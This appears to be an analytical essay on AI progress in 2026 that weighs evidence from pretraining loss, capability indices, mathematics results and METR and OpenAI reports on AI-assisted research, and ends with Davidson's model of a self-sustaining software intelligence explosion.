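Pretraining contributed more to progress in 2026 than in the two years before, but it is unclear whether it contributed more than any other stage. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss was falling about seven times as fast as before, and Anthropic's fell too. Capability gains did not closely follow the fall in loss, as with Anthropic's first three Fable 5 models, according to figures reported by 凤凰网.

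| Model | Loss | AECI | Fall in loss | Gain in AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 | – | – |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.002 | 4.7 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.011 | 4.8 |

Anthropic gained almost the same number of points from each update, although the second update lowered the loss more than five times as much as the first. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. Post-training therefore still mattered a lot, even while pretraining was improving quickly.

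At OpenAI, a given fall in loss has also come with a smaller gain in capability than before. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI score rose by 10 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27 points. At the earlier rate, the second fall would have raised the score by about 50 points, even without any progress in post-training. Better prediction of code may now help less with the tasks in the index, or the index may not measure all of its benefits.

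Models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which could also explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while the ECI did not. METR researchers proposed this on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a research note that went through less review than its usual reports.

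Anthropic's overall progress sped up. On Epoch AI's index, its best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then by about 22 a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and that most of the change probably came from AI helping with research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) notes that training compute had not started growing faster at the same time. Faster compute growth is therefore unlikely to explain the speedup, but AI help could have improved any stage, from choosing pretraining text to building reinforcement learning environments.

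nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic just came late to large-scale reinforcement learning, has a further argument. If reasoning training and AI help had each doubled the pace of the whole field, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company appears to have doubled its own pace once. The argument is a good reason to doubt that AI help explains the whole acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect at Anthropic.

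OpenAI's drop in loss is similarly hard to interpret, because gw may be right that it came from a backlog of pretraining research. METR saw internal evidence from Anthropic that could help settle the matter, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even those who saw it remain uncertain.

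## Whether further progress needs breakthroughs

Researchers who argue about whether AI needs breakthroughs often mean different things by "breakthrough", from a better training setting to a replacement for language models.

### What counts as a breakthrough

The most modest kind of advance is an improvement to existing training methods, such as a better filter for web pages or a fix for rounding errors in reinforcement learning. Each one saves some compute or adds a little ability, and the savings multiply. Microsoft AI planned its MAI-Thinking-1 project around this process, which it calls building a "hill-climbing machine".

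Some of these improvements are large. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the company, which develops coding models, made pretraining more than ten times as efficient. It puts the gains over Kimi K2 at 2.5-fold for Kimi K3 and 3.3-fold for Meta's Muse Spark, two newer models from other companies. Magic measured loss on private code, which helps rule out memorised answers, but it is reporting on its own method.

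A bigger change is a new way to use compute. Before o1, a developer with ten times as many chips would mostly have pretrained a larger model. Afterwards it could also use them for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, where early gains came much faster. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had built poker programs, said in 2024 that letting one think for 20 seconds in a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Game-playing programs had used extra thinking time for decades, so the advance in 2024 was making it work for language models.

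The most ambitious breakthrough would be a new kind of learning system. It might learn a skill from a few examples, keep learning while people use it, and judge its own work without a program to check it. The scaling laws for today's models might not apply to such a system.

These kinds of breakthrough differ in how predictable they are. Suppose a company tests 1,000 small ideas a year, 5% of them work, and each success makes training 3.65% more efficient. On average, efficiency would improve sixfold a year, about the rate Epoch AI's researchers estimate. Luck would make only a modest difference, with the yearly gain falling between 4.7-fold and 7.7-fold about two years in three. By contrast, if a new kind of learning system has a 10% chance of appearing each year, there is a 35% chance that it will not appear within a decade.

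### The argument that progress depends on new ideas

The case for dependence on breakthroughs has four premises:

1. Every stage of the scaling paradigm has diminishing returns.
2. Developers cannot keep multiplying their resources at the present rate.
3. Progress will therefore slow unless somebody has new ideas.
4. Nobody can schedule new ideas.

The evidence for diminishing returns is strong. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, and performance in a reinforcement learning run levels off at a ceiling. But a better base model raises that ceiling, so a developer who improves both pretraining and reinforcement learning can keep making progress after work on either one alone would have stalled.

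Limited resources will also constrain scaling, although it is uncertain when. In 2024 Brown asked whether anyone would train models that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Compute could keep growing at its present rate until 2030, or its growth could slow within a few years.

How much progress would then slow depends on how quickly methods improve. If spending stopped growing, training compute would rise only 1.49-fold a year, in line with chip performance per dollar, instead of fivefold. If efficiency still improved sixfold a year, the combined yearly increase would be ninefold instead of thirtyfold. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at 64% of its present pace, or 46% with the lower estimate of 1.9-fold efficiency gains. Both figures are somewhat too high because researchers would also have fewer new chips for the experiments that find better methods.

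Better methods are themselves new ideas, so the argument depends on what "new ideas" means. If the term includes small improvements, progress would slow badly without them, but a large company finds them fairly regularly. Nobody can schedule the invention of a new kind of learning system, but if the term means only that, progress would not necessarily slow much without one. The argument works only if its last two premises are both true under the same meaning of "new ideas".

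New ways to spend compute best fit the description of a breakthrough, and they are rare. One example, the turn to reasoning models, accounts for much of the rise in capability scores since 2024. It came just as larger pretraining runs were starting to give disappointing results, but developers cannot assume that a replacement will always be ready when an older method stops working as well.

AI labs can sometimes anticipate a breakthrough. In late 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it says it met that goal by its own measurements. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps, according to The Decoder. Within about seven months, GPT-6.2 Astra had a much lower pretraining loss. OpenAI's staff could see unreleased work when they made these forecasts, and an idea that outsiders could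 not have predicted may already have been working in a lab for a year.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), made the best-known case for new ideas in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In his account, researchers tried many ideas from roughly 2012 to 2020, then mostly scaled a single recipe from 2020 to 2025, which companies liked because it was a low-risk way to invest. Sutskever thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make models different but would not transform everything. He therefore expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

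One improvement Sutskever expects is wider use of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that the previous moves were bad without finishing the game. Similarly, a good value function could show after a thousand steps that a model's approach was failing, long before the attempt was graded pass or fail. Sutskever thinks this would make training more efficient, but that a model could learn the same things more slowly without it. A value function would therefore be an improvement to the existing recipe.

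Sutskever's deeper concern is that models generalise much worse than people do. He imagines two students who both become good at competitive programming, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then create more. He also suspects that companies design reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

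One objection is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he concludes that people must have a better general method of learning. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because people may learn mathematics by reusing older abilities such as language and spatial reasoning. Sutskever also suggests that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, matching human learning might take more compute as well as a better method.

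Sutskever also argues that ideas are now scarcer than compute. In the 1990s, researchers with good ideas often lacked the computers to demonstrate them. But AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the deep learning boom in 2012, needed only two graphics chips. The first experiments with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 2017-generation chips, which he compares to about two modern ones.

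Patel replied that other researchers adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. Both points can be true, since confirming an idea may take far more compute than finding it. If a method helps only in large runs, a company with few chips might discard it after a small test.

Sutskever has a commercial interest in the answer. SSI had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that SSI's research budget is more competitive than it looks, because larger companies spend much of their money serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. He says he has ideas about how to make models learn more like people, but won't discuss them in public, so outsiders cannot judge them.

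He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements and progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025). The fast progress of 2026 therefore does not refute his claim, but it does make the claim less useful for forecasting, because a system that lacks something important can still improve rapidly and do much valuable work.

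### Sceptics and optimists about the current approach

Gary Marcus (2025) was much more pessimistic in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, first argued in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He objected that predicting words is different from understanding them, and that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding. In February 2025 he concluded that pure scaling had failed. He pointed to the persistent errors of reasoning models and to xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still sometimes made basic mistakes in mathematics and spelling.

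The Grok comparison is weak evidence that scaling had failed. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, 15 times the compute removes about 38% of the reducible loss, so a model could match that forecast and still make some basic mistakes. The comparison is better evidence against Elon Musk's promise that Grok 3 would be the smartest AI on Earth.

Marcus was right that pretraining alone did not drive progress at OpenAI in those years. He also accepted that longer reasoning would help for a while, but noted that developers were demonstrating it mainly in mathematics and programming, where they could produce large amounts of verified data. He concluded that the industry was making only "mild improvements", that many companies would probably never recover their investments, and that a major correction might come soon. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has since grown more than tenfold.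 Investors may still lose money, but the improvements were large enough for customers to pay for them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast in December 2025 that it put about half of its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected human-level AI to need both. An even split makes sense for a company that does not know which will matter more, so it is weak evidence of how much each contributes.

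Pachocki is more optimistic about pretraining than Sutskever or Marcus. He thinks the key to understanding how AI advances is progress in training better predictors of text. According to overfeed.news, he writes that we could "conceivably" see an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances as soon as 2027. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reports that Pachocki expects AI-driven research to trigger it. On this view, further progress may well need new ideas, but people would not have to come up with all of them.

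Pachocki also expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's internal model has a loss of 0.732. At the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach that range two and a half to four months after the internal model. At the average pace since GPT-4, it would take nine to fifteen months. Neither calculation shows which abilities would appear.

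### Learning during use

People who call for a new kind of learning system usually point to specific abilities that current models lack. One is continual learning, or learning from experience after training has ended. A new employee is usually far more useful after six months, but a language model's parameters normally don't change after its release, no matter how many conversations it has. Sutskever thinks an advanced AI might resemble a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

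Developers partly make up for this by giving the model a written record of its earlier work. OpenAI reports that two settings improved GPT-5.6's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long record so the model can continue. The model improved during the task without any change to its parameters.

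Such a record works well for facts and decisions. A skill learned through practice, such as recognising which of a client's complaints are serious, may be harder to write down. Companies can train a new model every few months on what they have learned from the last one, so some continual learning already happens between releases. But a general-purpose model cannot absorb the private details of every workplace in this way.

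These substitutes have been good enough for rapid progress so far. OpenAI says its automated research intern can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. No one knows whether the same methods would let an AI do a job that lasts years, where a new kind of learning system would have the clearest advantage.

### Learning from few examples

Language models need far more text than people do. A child who hears and reads 20,000 words a day would take in about 110 million words by age 15, or roughly 150 million tokens. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as many. This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model knows far more facts than any 15-year-old and the child also learns from sight, touch and conversation. But the ratio is far too large for those differences alone to explain, unless children inherit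 a great deal from evolution.

However, a trained model can often learn a new rule from a few examples in its instructions. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability by having the player explore an unknown game and work out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

This is strong evidence that a language model can learn some new tasks as quickly as a person, at least when the task is small and the feedback is clear. It counts against the broad claim that models can only repeat what they practised. It does not show that they can learn a whole new field from one textbook, which is closer to what Sutskever's student could do after 100 hours of practice.

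Improving how well models learn from limited data does not obviously require a new kind of system either. In small pretraining experiments, Kim and colleagues found methods that improved models as much as training on 5.17 times as much text would. Closing a 200,000-fold gap would take between seven and eight fivefold improvements, if their effects multiplied. Researchers may not find that many, but they can measure each step by training on a fixed amount of text and comparing the losses.

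### Judgement where nobody can check the answer

Judgement on open-ended tasks is the hardest ability to assess. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to improve quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work than on its capabilities.

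We would expect this gap because reinforcement learning depends on checkable tasks. Tasks that are hard to check are also hard to measure, since a benchmark needs an agreed answer or a reliable judge. We therefore have the fewest results on the tasks where models may be weakest, and some of the apparent gap could come from the lack of good tests.

The rapid growth of AI revenue suggests that the gains extend beyond benchmarks, because customers pay for help with many tasks that cannot be graded automatically. But this evidence is rough. Coding agents brought in much of the new revenue in 2026, and code is among the easier things to check. Customers may also be paying for fast work that a person then corrects, rather than for good judgement.

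### Mathematics and forecasts in 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that the current approach can produce new ideas. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast programs can approximate the best solution to many problems. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

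djbinder found no evidence that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a computer can search for without much insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had produced over the past decade. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that its proof contains a completely new construction.

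These results contradict the view that language models can only recombine familiar solutions, at least where a proof can be checked. They also weaken the case that major discoveries require a new kind of learning system. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. These stages are familiar, but they can include new methods, so the results do not prove that the methods of 2025 would have been enough.

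Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI. A proof checker can confirm a result completely, without laboratory work or clinical trials. The problems had also been written down in advance, so a count of solved problems does not measure the separate skill of choosing a question that nobody has asked.

Forecasts offer a broader test, because people who expected scaling to stall should have predicted slower progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

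Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but Todd counted $100 billion by July.

The record is good evidence against expecting an imminent slowdown only because each stage has diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence about whether progress needs breakthroughs, since the forecasters who were wrong could have underestimated either the existing methods or the supply of new ideas. A limit on money or chips might also take much longer than eighteen months to appear.

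### How much AI research AI already does

If AI can find new constructions in mathematics, it may also find better ways to train AI. Most research on training is easier to check than legal advice but harder than a proof. Researchers can test a new method by training a model with it, but the test uses compute, and a good result in a small run may not carry over to a large one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents used by its researchers ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Because this figure only measures running time, it doesn't show how much an hour of agent work is worth. The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August, although the company's computing capacity had grown as well.

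A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the figure for mid-August.

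Agents did much less of the work that would lead to breakthroughs. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text they produced, according to OpenAI's September figures. That fraction may slightly understate their role, since deciding what to do takes fewer words than writing a program. But OpenAI also reports that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide what to scale. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

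The work that people still do limits how much faster research can go. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the overall speed. In a LessWrong discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader argued that useful code output can at most double if each piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work originally took half the time. By this argument, a larger rise means that people are writing code they would not have bothered with before, or that the other work has sped up too. Another reader reported that when code became easier to produce, a team could test more product ideas, but good ones turned up about as often as before.

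Company-wide results avoid some of these problems because they measure the models that the research produces. METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic this way. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's capability scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

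When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be 1.18 times as fast as before. AI help would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6, or 1.3 if the overall pace is the lower estimate of 1.4 times.

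METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. But the assessment mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and the 80% figure is a judgement, since nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. The estimates suggest that AI is already helping to improve existing methods, but do not show whether it has produced the kind of idea that led to reasoning models.

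### Whether the process could sustain itself

If better AI speeds up AI research, the results could speed it up again. Davidson examines whether this loop could keep accelerating with a nearly constant supply of chips, an outcome known as a software intelligence explosion. His analysis depends on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency, r is 1. Diminishing returns make r smaller, because ideas become harder to find.

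In a simple version of the loop, AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the research the same chips can do. If r is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 21% less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.75, each doubling takes about 26% longer, and the acceleration fades. The boundary between these two cases is an r of 1. Progress can therefore speed up despite diminishing returns, as long as research effort grows quickly enough to compensate.

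Scale-dependent methods can make r look too high, because part of their past benefit came from larger training runs and would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing. In Davidson's example, a 3.3-fold gain shrinks to 2.5-fold at constant compute, a 24% reduction on the logarithmic scale used for growth rates. The same correction would lower an apparent r of 1.2 to 0.91, so the loop would fade instead of accelerating.

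Davidson thinks the real correction is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. If the methods in his example arrived evenly over the year and the company measured them every three months, the correction would shrink from 24% to about 7%, and an apparent r of 1.2 would fall only to 1.11. His conclusion depends on a guess about how often companies measure their progress, and they rarely publish those measurements.

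A shortage of compute for experiments could be a bigger obstacle. Suppose research depends equally on researchers' work and compute for experiments, so that doubling only the work multiplies the total effort by 1.4. With the experiments fixed, the loop would need an r above 2 to keep accelerating. Better algorithms would lower that threshold by letting researchers run more useful experiments on the same chips, but probably by less for methods that they can test only in very large runs. OpenAI already says that compute constrains its research and may become a more important constraint as AI removes others.

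The loop is also more informative about the pace of small improvements than about the discovery of a new kind of learning system. Faster research would allow more attempts at such a discovery, but nobody knows how many it would take. For measurable improvements, Davidson asks companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would let outsiders estimate r without guessing at the correction.
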